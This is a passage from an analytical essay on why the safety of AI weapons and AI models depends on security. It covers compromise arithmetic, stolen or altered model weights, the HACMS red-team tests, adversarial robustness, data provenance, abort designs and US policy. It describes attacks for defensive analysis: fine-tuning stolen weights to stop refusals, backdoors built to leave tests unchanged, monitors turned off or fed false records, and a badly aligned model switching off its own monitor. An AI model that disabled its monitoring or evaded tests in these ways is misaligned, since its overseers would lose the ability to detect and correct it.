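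Topcu and colleagues call security "a necessary condition for assured autonomy". This is partly true by definition, since they call a system secure if it behaves as designed even under attack, and a system that doesn't can't be relied on under attack. But they also say that nobody can trust an autonomous system to behave as intended if it is vulnerable to cyberattack at all, and that autonomous systems rest on large layers of older software known to contain vulnerabilities. Taken literally, their standard would rule out nearly every autonomous system in use, including many that have worked well for years, so a useful version of the claim has to allow for degrees of security.

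### What a small chance of compromise does

The total chance of a harmful error combines the drone's performance when intact with its performance when compromised:

total = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker has compromised the drone, *a* is its rate of harmful errors when intact, and *b* is the rate when compromised. Suppose an intact drone makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000 engagements, a compromised one in 1 of 2, and the chance of compromise is 1%. The overall error rate is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%. That is six times the rate measured in tests, and compromised drones account for more than four-fifths of it.

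Halving the intact drone's error rate would cut the total error rate by only about 8%, while halving the chance of compromise would cut it by about 42%. Even if the model never made a mistake on its own, the total would still be 0.5%.

The two sources of error are equal when *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*), which in this example is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The balance depends heavily on how accurate the weapon is to begin with:

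| Error rate when intact | Total error rate if *p* is 1% | Share caused by compromise | Chance of compromise at which both sources are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.45% | 9% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 1.49% | 34% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 98% | 0.02% |

Security becomes more important as the AI makes fewer mistakes. An army with a weapon that is wrong in 5% of engagements should probably improve the model first. If engineers then cut that rate to 0.01% without improving security, almost all of the remaining danger would come from attackers.

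All these figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to *p*, the chance of compromise, which is the hardest number to estimate. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, compromise would cause only a third of the errors made by a drone that is wrong in 0.1% of engagements when intact. *b* is also uncertain. An attacker who wants to stay hidden might misdirect only one attack in a hundred, and many attempts to redirect a drone would only crash it.

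### Why a good record can mislead

The formula gives an average, which can be far from any actual outcome. Suppose a fleet of drones shares the same software and carries out 10,000 engagements in a campaign. The fleet makes about 10 harmful errors if it isn't compromised and about 5,000 if it is. With a 1% chance of compromise, the average is about 60 errors per campaign, but no campaign would have close to 60.

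An army that judged the fleet by its record would therefore see about 10 errors per campaign and conclude that the error rate was 0.1%. Even after 50 campaigns, there would be a 61% chance that no compromise had happened (0.99<sup>50</sup>), in which case the record would be accurate but would leave out most of the risk.

Attackers can also choose when to act. Anderson and Needham compared security engineering to programming a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) contrasts this with what it calls Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong at random. Suppose 1 in 100 engagements takes place near a crowd. About 1% of random errors will happen near crowds, but an attacker can cause every error near one. The same number of errors could then endanger crowds up to 100 times as often.

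A backdoor is the worst case of this problem because an attacker designs it to leave test results unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an example of test evasion from outside AI, in which Volkswagen built cars to get past emissions monitors. Regulators had tested real cars, but the results didn't apply to ordinary driving because the manufacturer had made the cars behave differently during tests.

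Testers can reduce this problem by attacking the system themselves, but the results don't give an error rate as test flights do. Even if ten red teams fail to break in, the next attacker may succeed because they have learned from other attackers, have more time or know about a new flaw. Evidence for a low *p* therefore has to come partly from the system's design, for instance from a proof that one program can't alter another.

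### Stolen models, altered models and disabled monitors

The same reasoning applies to general-purpose AI models. A company that releases one relies on several protections. It trains the model to pursue what its developers intend (alignment) and to refuse dangerous requests. It may also run filters and monitoring programs on its own computers and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Before release, testers judge the model with these protections in place.

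The model's weights hold the effects of this training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers without the company's filters or monitoring, and the company has no account to close. They can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests. The company's own copy may be as safe as before, but the company's safety test results no longer apply to every copy in use.

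Confidentiality matters more here than for the example drone, because an enemy who copies the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks gains that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens stolen weights to those that companies publish on purpose, except that stolen weights may come without any of the precautions developers take before publication.

Security at the leading companies may not be good enough to prevent this. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale developed by RAND. This suggests they can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by the most capable states. Anthropic replied that protection against such states needs more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities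 and it used several layers of protection.

The ratings come from two unnamed people, so outsiders can't check them. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, although a state that stole a model would have little reason to announce it. There is fairly good evidence that theft is possible, but none about how often it happens.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The group ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing them came eighth. The paper discloses a conflict of interest: several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments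 and could profit from some of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

Some safeguards can still work after a model's weights are stolen. Researchers have removed dangerous material from training data so that a model never learns it, an approach that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found useful "but not unbreakable". A safety case based on what a model can't do therefore depends less on keeping the weights secret than one based on what the model refuses to do.

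An intruder who changes a model's weights may do more damage than one who steals them, because the company's customers then use the altered model. Alignment research would offer little protection if the model in use were no longer the one researchers had trained and tested. Nobody has publicly shown such sabotage at a leading AI company, and it may be hard to do without affecting the model's normal performance.

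Disabling a monitor may be simpler. Suppose an AI agent carries out a million tasks a day and attempts something harmful in 1 of 10,000, and a monitoring program blocks 95% of those attempts. On a normal day, 5 of the 100 harmful attempts succeed. If somebody turns off the monitor or feeds it false records for a day, all 100 succeed, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that attackers can target safety mechanisms themselves.

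The attacker might even be the AI itself. One of the research areas that experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked among the most cost-effective concerns advanced systems that could attack the computers they run on. If a badly aligned model could switch off its own monitor, its developers would need good security to contain the failure and protect people, in addition to keeping outsiders away from the model.

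### Secure weapons that hit the wrong people

One objection is that a secure weapon can still be unsafe. If the example drone's model can't distinguish a radar truck from a fire engine, the drone will attack fire engines even if nobody hacks it. The missiles that hit the school in Minab went where the planners had sent them. Lin and colleagues give the civilian example of a medical AI system that keeps its data safe from thieves but treats patients badly because of bias.

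The objection is correct that security alone doesn't make AI safe, but the argument is only that AI can't be safe without it. The objection is more useful as a warning about budgets and publicity. For example, a government might present a digital signature on a model file as proof that a weapon is safe, when the signature only proves that nobody has changed the model since someone signed it.

A related objection is that ordinary error may be a larger problem than hacking. The public record supports this, since it contains no confirmed case of anyone hacking a weapon to make it attack a new target, while mistakes by people and software have killed many. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, imagines a surveillance drone whose vision system fails over a cluttered landscape. The drone crosses a tense border by accident, without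 anyone hacking it, and the neighbouring country may take this for an attack.

If the chance of compromise is below the break-even point calculated above, an army should spend its next euro or dollar on reducing ordinary error. But it still has to show that the chance is that low. The two problems also overlap. Lin and colleagues note that attackers can exploit a safety flaw, such as a predictable bias. If a model sometimes mistakes tarpaulin-covered lorries for radar trucks, fixing that error prevents accidents and stops an enemy from exploiting it.

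In an undated article, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argues that discussion of AI safety has left out military systems, where the stakes are highest, and that failures in targeting are already a danger. It warns that weaknesses in the AI supply chain could lead, by accident or through an attack, to imprecise and unlawful targeting. Commercial and military secrecy also prevents independent testers from checking suppliers' claims. The institute concludes that the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until such evidence exists.

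"Silent" is too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues name command centres among the places where unsafe AI could cost lives, and Puscas's whole study is about international security. But the criticism is partly right. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, and none of the ten areas those experts rated most important is specifically about weapons, although several, such as permissions for AI agents, could apply to them. Much of the public evidence about the security of AI weapons comes from the armies and companies that build them.

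Whether the lack of evidence justifies a moratorium depends on who has to prove what. Operators in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have to show that a system is acceptably safe, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that military systems need explicit safety cases too. Under that rule, an army shouldn't field a weapon without evidence that it is secure. A government at war might answer that its existing weapons also kill bystanders, and that waiting can also do harm. The argument that safety depends on security doesn't settle that dispute, but it does mean that a government can't justify fielding the weapon solely with test results from weapons that haven't been hacked.

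### When a weapon can be safe without being secure

Some insecure systems are safe enough because physical limits keep them from doing much harm. Suppose an army tests a drone over an empty stretch of sea, and the drone has no warhead and only enough battery to fly two kilometres. If an attacker took full control, the army could lose the drone, but the attacker could hardly hurt anyone.

However, these limits must be outside the attacker's reach. A remote intruder who can edit the mission file can remove a geographic boundary set there, but can't install a bigger battery to extend the drone's range. A supplier or an insider might, so even a physical limit requires some assurance that the drone has the right parts. Checking parts is usually easier than checking software, since a battery, for example, can be weighed.

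Security can also reduce safety. A lock that blocks an account after three wrong passwords keeps out an intruder, but it may also keep out an operator who is trying to stop an attack. Publishing how a model works helps outsiders find its faults, but it also helps enemies exploit them. Training a model to resist deceptive images can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. In Puscas's scenario, engineers had given the drone its vision system partly to protect it against jamming and spoofing, and that system failed at the border.

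Patches cause the most persistent conflict between security and safety, because each one changes the system that testers approved. Topcu and colleagues leave open when an update should require a new certificate. A weapon may fly for months with a known flaw if every patch requires one, but if no patch does, the certificate will soon describe software that the weapon no longer runs.

An army deciding whether to install a security patch before testers finish checking it can compare two risks. Suppose the known flaw gives an attacker a 2% chance of compromising a drone during the wait, and a compromised drone is wrong half the time. Waiting then adds about 1 percentage point to the error rate. If the unchecked patch has a 1% chance of damaging the drone's recognition so badly that the drone is wrong in a tenth of engagements, installing it immediately adds about 0.1 points, so the army should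 install it. If the flaw is so hard to reach that the chance of compromise is only 0.1%, waiting adds 0.05 points and is the better choice.

So conflicts between safety and security don't refute the argument. The army could compare the two risks only because both led to the same harm, an attack on the wrong target. But these conflicts count against using the slogan as a guide to design, since the most secure option isn't always the safest.

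### The version that survives

The objections rule out the claim that every insecure system is unsafe, and they leave a more exact one. Let *T* be the highest rate of harmful errors that a government or regulator would accept. The weapon meets that standard if the total in the earlier formula is no higher than *T*. When a compromised weapon is more dangerous than an intact one, this means that:

*p* ≤ (*T* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

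If *T* is 0.2% and the other figures are as before, the chance of compromise can be at most about 0.2%. If physical limits cut the error rate of a compromised drone from 50% to 5%, the army can accept a chance of compromise of about 2%. If they cut that error rate to 0.2% or less, the drone meets the standard even if it is certain to be compromised. But if the intact drone is wrong in more than 0.2% of engagements, better security cannot make it acceptable.

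So if a system could do serious harm in an attacker's hands, a claim that it is safe needs evidence that the chance of compromise is low enough. How low depends on how much harm people are prepared to accept, so a surveillance drone and a drone with a warhead need different levels of security even if they run the same software. An army that has measured only *a* knows how well its weapon works when nobody interferes with it, but in a war somebody will probably try to.

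## Designing weapons that resist and survive compromise

An intruder who wants to change what a drone attacks has to get false software or data onto it, reach the part that controls targeting, and do so before anyone stops the flight. Designers can defend against each step. They can also add simple limits that still hold if an attacker gets past those defences.

### Signed software and checked start-up

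The example drone's army could digitally sign the drone's software, model and mission file, and the drone would refuse any file without a valid signature. If the army signed each file separately, an intruder could combine the current model with a genuine mission file from last month that names a different box. To prevent this, the army can sign one list that contains the mission number and a hash of every file. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and altering one digit of the file changes the hash. The drone must also refuse any version older than the last one it accepted, or the intruder could reinstall software with a known flaw.

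Signatures don't help if an intruder can replace the program that checks them. Secure boot is meant to prevent that. The chip maker builds a small piece of code and a public key into the chip, where other software can't change them. When the drone powers up, this code checks the first program before running it, the first program checks the second, and so on up to the model and the mission file. Engineers call this built-in code and key the root of trust.

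A root of trust can contain flaws too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes one in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Anthropic's researchers had an AI model review the code, and it found a flaw in the update process that could let the chip run unverified firmware, the low-level software beneath the operating system. The flaw already had a patch when Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) came out on 2 December. A similar flaw in a cheap drone might last longer, because simple devices often can't receive updates remotely (Hamad and Steinhorst, *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, 2023).

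A signature doesn't help if an intruder moves the corners of the box on the planning computer before an officer signs. A second officer could enter the corners from the commander's written order on a separate computer, which would block the signature if the two versions differed. Secure boot checks files only at start-up, so it doesn't stop an enemy from exploiting a flaw in a genuine program during the flight.

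### The HACMS tests

Designers can limit what an intruder reaches by dividing the software into separate compartments. DARPA tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). HACMS relied on formal verification, in which engineers write a specification of exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code meets it. A computer checks the proof.

HACMS used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly with or without pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team first had six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and their source code. The testers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*,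 by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that they compromised the helicopter within an hour. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) recounts that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to cyberattack.

The HACMS engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code in programming languages that rule out many common errors. They proved that the new software would drop any message that lacked valid authentication or had the wrong format. The red team had the new source code and another six weeks, but failed to break in by radio.

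In the next phase, the engineers added a camera program that ran on ordinary, unverified Linux and confined it to its own partition with the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what memory each program can use and which programs can communicate. The designers of seL4 had proved that it enforces these limits. The red team started with administrator access inside the camera's partition on both vehicles, so they could run any code there. After six weeks, they had not escaped from the partition or disrupted either vehicle's flight. In one test they destroyed the quadcopter's camera program in mid-air, and the quadcopter kept flying normally.

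The last phase imitated a corrupt maintenance worker and a compromised supplier. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which the helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, and its safety pilot never touched the controls. During the flight, a virus from a USB stick and malicious camera software attacked the mission computer. The camera software tried to change the helicopter's route and send it into forbidden airspace. The attacks affected some subsystems but not the safe operation of the aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019).

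Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later also failed to break into the verified quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* explains how a red team hijacked an unprotected version by entering through the camera and overwriting the encryption keys for the command link.

This is unusually good evidence that a defence works, because the testers knew the design, had a foothold on board and had easily compromised the original vehicles. Most of the published accounts come from people who built or funded the software, but Cofer and colleagues also quote the red team's final report. The red team found no failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the final phase. Its report called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", which is a weaker claim than "unhackable", as some have described them.

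### What HACMS left open

The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the remote tests excluded physical attacks. The seL4 proofs also rest on assumptions. In 2019, *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* listed three limitations: nobody had yet verified the code that starts the kernel, the proofs used a simplified model of the processor's memory caches, and they didn't rule out information leaks through timing.

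Cofer and colleagues also assumed that any order from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. They see no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over such a user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the guarantee about messages protects only against malformed ones, so an order with valid authentication but the wrong coordinates would pass.

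The camera is the biggest difficulty for a weapon that uses AI. HACMS treated the camera software as something the aircraft could lose, whereas the example drone needs it to choose a target. Even the helicopter sometimes took directions from its camera. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera could lock on to a place on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the aircraft would then circle it. A partition around the drone's model would keep an intruder from rewriting the steering program. But the steering program has to follow the model's choice of target, so an intruder inside the partition could still send the drone to the wrong lorry.

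### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. The kernel took two person-years to design and write, and the proof took 11 more, plus nine for research on the tools. Fisher and colleagues therefore advised engineers to verify only the most important code, and to write the proof alongside new code instead of verifying an existing program.

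AI is weakening the case for that advice. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote for 123 existing open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Libraries are code that other programs use, for example to decode pictures. The work took a few weeks, and a proof checker called Rocq confirmed the results.

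Each proof covers a small test program that feeds data into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these programs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. In some cases it had to fix bugs first.

Attackers often break into computers through memory errors, so such proofs would help to protect a drone. But these proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. An army whose drones use another kind of chip would need new proofs. "Doesn't crash" is also a much weaker property than those proved for seL4, because a library could satisfy it even if it turned every picture upside down.

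### Why nobody can prove that a model recognises a truck

Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that a proof needs a specification to compare the code with, and somebody has to write it first. The drone's area limit is easy to specify. Whenever the fuze is armed, the drone's computed position must lie inside the box. Engineers can express that as a few inequalities and prove that a program satisfies them.

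A specification for the recognition model would require it to label every picture of a radar truck "radar truck" and no other picture, but nobody has a mathematical definition of such a picture. The definition would have to include trucks in snow, under nets, half hidden behind a barn and of a type built next year, and exclude every fire engine and dummy. The army's closest substitute is its set of labelled pictures, which is incomplete and may contain false labels. Engineers can prove that the drone's computer multiplies the model's weights correctly, but that proof would also hold for a model with a backdoor.

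Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems, and warn that learning can produce parts too complex to analyse. A recent experiment, reported by Help Net Security, suggests that clear requirements help even with ordinary code. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs by reasoning informally about whether the code was correct. It found all 21 when they told it which rule the code should obey, but only 8 when it had to work out the rule itself.

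### Training on attacked pictures

Since nobody can prove that a model recognises trucks, engineers try to make it harder to fool. The main method, adversarial training, shows the model altered pictures during training. It solves this problem:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max *L*(*f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with |*δ<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

The part in square brackets describes how an attacker makes an adversarial example, by finding the small change *δ* that most increases the loss *L*. Training then adjusts the model's weights, *θ*, to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. If the software takes ten steps to find each change, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

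It also makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, the model labelled 74% of pictures correctly. Without an attack it got about 94% right, while ordinary models get close to 100%. The researchers predicted that bigger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack only slowly, to a ceiling of about 90%.

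That loss of accuracy would affect a weapon on every flight, whether or not anyone attacked it. Suppose adversarial training raised the share of ordinary lorries that the example drone accepts from 1% to 3%. With 200 such lorries in the box, it would accept an average of 6 instead of 2. The training would reduce wrong attacks only if it prevented attackers from adding more than four wrong targets per flight on average.

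The protection is also strongest against the kind of change that the model saw in training. A model trained to ignore faint noise may still misidentify an object with a printed patch on it. Engineers can train on patches too, but the enemy can then try a different kind of change. DARPA's SABER red team may eventually show how such models perform outdoors.

### Guarantees within a stated size of change

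Certified robustness replaces trial attacks with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size could alter the label. The proof doesn't show that the label is correct.

In one widely used method, randomised smoothing, the computer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and lets the model vote on the label. If one label wins a share *p* of the votes, and *p* is more than half, no change smaller than *R* can make it lose:

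*R* = *σ* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here *σ* (sigma) is the strength of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each brightness value. If *σ* is 0.25 and 99% of the copies vote for "lorry", *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

More noise allows guarantees against larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) tested this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With *σ* at 0.25, the model labelled 67% of the photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a guarantee against changes of up to 0.5. With four times as much noise, it labelled only 44% correctly. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*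 (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the share labelled correctly with that guarantee from 49% to 71% by using a second model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

A change of 0.5 is tiny, however. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, which counts as a change of √3, or about 1.7. The guarantee doesn't cover even that one pixel, so it gives no protection against a painted roof.

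*PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), offers a guarantee against patches. It covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the model's answers. At least one of the covers hides the whole patch, so the model gives at least one answer that the patch can't influence. On ImageNet, the method labelled 83.9% of pictures correctly, and for 62.1% it could guarantee the right label against any square patch filling up to 2% of the picture. The results might be worse from a drone's height, because a cover big enough to hide a patch on a lorry's roof could hide most of the lorry. Neither method helps against a convincing dummy, since nobody has altered the picture.

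### Records of where data came from

These methods protect a model trained on clean data. To defend against poisoned data, an army can record which camera took each training picture and when, who labelled it, and who changed it later. Each person signs their entry in the record along with a hash of the picture, so nobody can swap the picture or rewrite the entry without leaving evidence.

In the earlier example, a dishonest employee planted 300 pictures of lorries with orange squares among 10,000 training pictures. Suppose ten people labelled 1,000 pictures each, and the developer recorded who labelled each one. If the drone later attacks a lorry with an orange roof, investigators can find who labelled the similar pictures, remove all of that person's work and train a new model.

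The records can also help before anything goes wrong. The army could train five models, each on the work of two labellers, and accept a target only if at least three agree. One dishonest labeller can corrupt only one of the five models, so the orange square would get one vote. This protection again reduces accuracy, because each model learns from 2,000 pictures instead of 10,000.

Keeping records doesn't by itself make a model less accurate, but records that show where a picture came from can't confirm that its label is true. If the army's own drone photographs a dummy radar truck, the label may be wrong even though the record is perfect. A developer who starts from a public model usually has no such records for the data used to train it. There is also little public evidence of how often records have exposed poisoned data.

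### Working back from the loss

All these defences start from a known kind of attack, whereas Young and Leveson's method, STPA-Sec, starts from a loss that the designers want to prevent, such as the death of bystanders. The designers then list the hazards, which are system states that could lead to that loss, such as an armed drone heading for an object that no commander approved.

The designers then draw a diagram of who and what controls the drone, and look for commands that could cause the hazard. A command can be unsafe because the computer gives it when it shouldn't, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it going for too long. For example, an order to dive is unsafe outside the box, as is an order to arm the warhead over the army's own troops. The designers ask how a fault or an attacker could produce each command only after they have identified the unsafe ones.

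*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a trial of the method in a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University. A blue team defended a swarm of unarmed drones that guarded the edge of a base, and an AI agent helped one person supervise the drones. A red team planned attacks without knowing how the system worked inside. Both teams used versions of STPA-Sec and identified the same four losses, but the blue team ranked death and injury first, while the red team ranked the loss of sensitive information first.

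The red team came up with 21 attacks. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one attack, intruders dressed as friendly soldiers to avoid triggering an alert. It failed because the real soldiers wore printed markers that the drones could recognise. Another attack lured a drone away from the real intruders by exploiting the drones' tendency to investigate anything ambiguous. The blue team had no defence against this, and it succeeded. The blue team had also missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

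Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks and makes attackers look beyond the AI model to the rest of the system. The luring attack supports the second point, since it needed no flaw in the software. But the defenders missed about half of the attacks. This was also a single exercise with no comparison group, so it can't establish whether another method would have done better. The teams couldn't settle every attack by discussion, and they concluded that adversarial patches would need a practical test.

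### Limits outside the model's control

Designers who expect to miss some attacks can limit what a compromised drone is able to do. The best test of this came in the last phase of HACMS, when both aircraft had a geofence, a small program that overrides everything else to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The engineers had proved the helicopter's geofence correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. Neither malware from the maintenance worker nor malware in the camera could make the helicopter leave its set area.

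The example drone could have a second, very simple computer between the main one and the fuze. The warhead would arm only if both computers authorized it. The second computer couldn't choose a target, so an enemy who took over that computer alone could keep the warhead from arming but couldn't redirect the drone.

This works only if the two computers are independent. If an altered box reached the main computer on 1% of flights and the second computer missed the change 5% of the time, the drone would arm in the wrong area on 0.05% of flights. If both computers loaded their box from the same planning file, the figure would stay at 1%. Similarly, if both computers rely on satellite navigation, a spoofer can mislead them together about the drone's position. The attacks in the wargame also included blocking GPS to push a drone out of its permitted area. The second computer could instead check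 its position against motion sensors or terrain images.

A time limit needs no outside signal. If the second computer has its own clock and permanently disarms the warhead after 45 minutes, a drone that flies at 30 metres per second can't attack anything more than 81 kilometres from its launch point, whatever its files contain. Physical limits, such as a small battery, can also restrict the drone's range.

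Limiting the number of attacks limits the damage from an altered file that reaches many drones. The army could launch five of its fifty drones and inspect what they hit before arming the rest. If the inspection is accurate, at most five drones would attack the wrong targets, but the delay would also give the enemy time to move the real radar trucks.

None of these limits helps the drone recognise a truck, so if an intruder changes the target class to "lorry", the second computer will allow an attack on any lorry inside the box at the permitted time. A smaller box reduces the danger. If ordinary lorries are evenly spread, halving each side would cut the number inside from 200 to about 50.

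### Ways to abort, and how an enemy could use them

The last defence is to call off the attack. A drone can be designed to carry on unless it receives an order to stop, but jamming defeats this design by blocking the order. If the drone instead needs an operator's permission just before the strike, jamming makes it abort. This is safer for bystanders but gives the enemy an easy way to protect its trucks.

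Suppose 2 in every 100 drones head for a wrong target, jamming blocks all messages on 60% of flights, and an operator with a working link recognises half of the wrong targets:

| Design | Wrong attacks per 100 flights | Intended attacks per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| No way to abort | 2 | 98 |
| Stops if ordered | 1.6 | 98 |
| Needs permission | 0.4 | 39.2 |

Requiring permission prevents three-quarters of the wrong attacks that the stop order lets through, but it also prevents 60% of the intended ones. An army under heavy jamming would be tempted to switch the requirement off.

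An enemy might also forge the order to stop. To make this harder, the ground station can choose a long random number before launch and load only its hash onto the drone. To abort, the operators transmit the number, and the drone stops its attack if the number's hash matches the stored one. An enemy who captures the drone finds only the hash, which doesn't reveal the number. The receiver also handles only one message of fixed length, which leaves little code to attack. DARPA estimates that about 80% of recorded software flaws involve parsing, the step in which a program interprets the data it receives.

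A drone without a working link has to decide by itself when to abort. Hamad and Steinhorst argue that autonomous systems need onboard responses to attacks, because a remote security team may take days or weeks to respond and the attack may cut the connection. But an enemy can exploit automatic responses. One attack in the wargame was to make sensors fail to trigger the drones' fail-safes.

The danger then depends on what the drone does when it aborts. Many drones fly to a preset point if they lose contact. If the mission file sets that point, an intruder could move it to a town, and jamming could then send every drone there. The second computer should disarm the warhead before the drone flies there and store the point where the mission file can't change it.

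## National rules and the testing of weapon security

National rules set how many of these defences an army must build into a weapon and who checks that they work. The same ministry usually writes the rules, runs the tests and approves the weapon. The United States has published its rules in unusual detail, so outsiders can at least compare them with what its military does.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

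The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It makes the branch of the military that develops a weapon responsible for securing and testing it. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

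The example drone would need both reviews because its operators only tell it to look for radar trucks, and under the directive, naming a type of vehicle doesn't count as selecting a target. A drone like the Lupynis, whose pilot picks out one vehicle before letting go of the controls, is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision don't need one either. All of these weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on testing and security.

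Under those rules, the weapon's cybersecurity and protection against tampering must match the harm that "unauthorized parties" could cause by interfering with it. Its AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and testers must repeat their cyber tests as development continues. The weapon must also complete its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. The directive does not specify how to enforce these limits, so designers might rely on a limit in the mission file or on a separate computer.

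The directive's definition of failure includes cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, alongside coding errors and human mistakes, so officials can't treat hacking as separate from safety. But they only have to reduce failures to "acceptable levels", and the directive gives no number. The wording on attackers is broader than in 2012, when the Department of Defense was concerned with "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That phrase might not have covered a spoofer who misleads a drone without controlling it.

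Some systems and changes can escape the senior reviews. The directive excludes anything that isn't a weapon system, which may leave out targeting support software. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need, though the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules. A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. A retrained model could have the same purpose as the old one but contain a backdoor, and officials would have to judge whether the change was substantial without knowing the backdoor was there.

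It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of the text. That deadline passed on 3 September. The new version was still not public at the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which draws on the Washington Post. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

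President Trump's memorandum also sets new security duties. The Pentagon must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This was one of the issues in the Anthropic dispute. The requirement would also forbid a supplier from quietly sending a new model to a drone. The memorandum gave officials until 3 October to draw up baseline security practices and standard testing methods for AI, though they may keep some of these secret.

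A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, including one that compressed testing. According to his office, he asked whether the Pentagon had studied how adversaries might cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to make allies withdraw basing and overflight rights. This is a plausible aim for a hacker, since redirecting a single drone into an ally's town might achieve it.

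### What Congress requires

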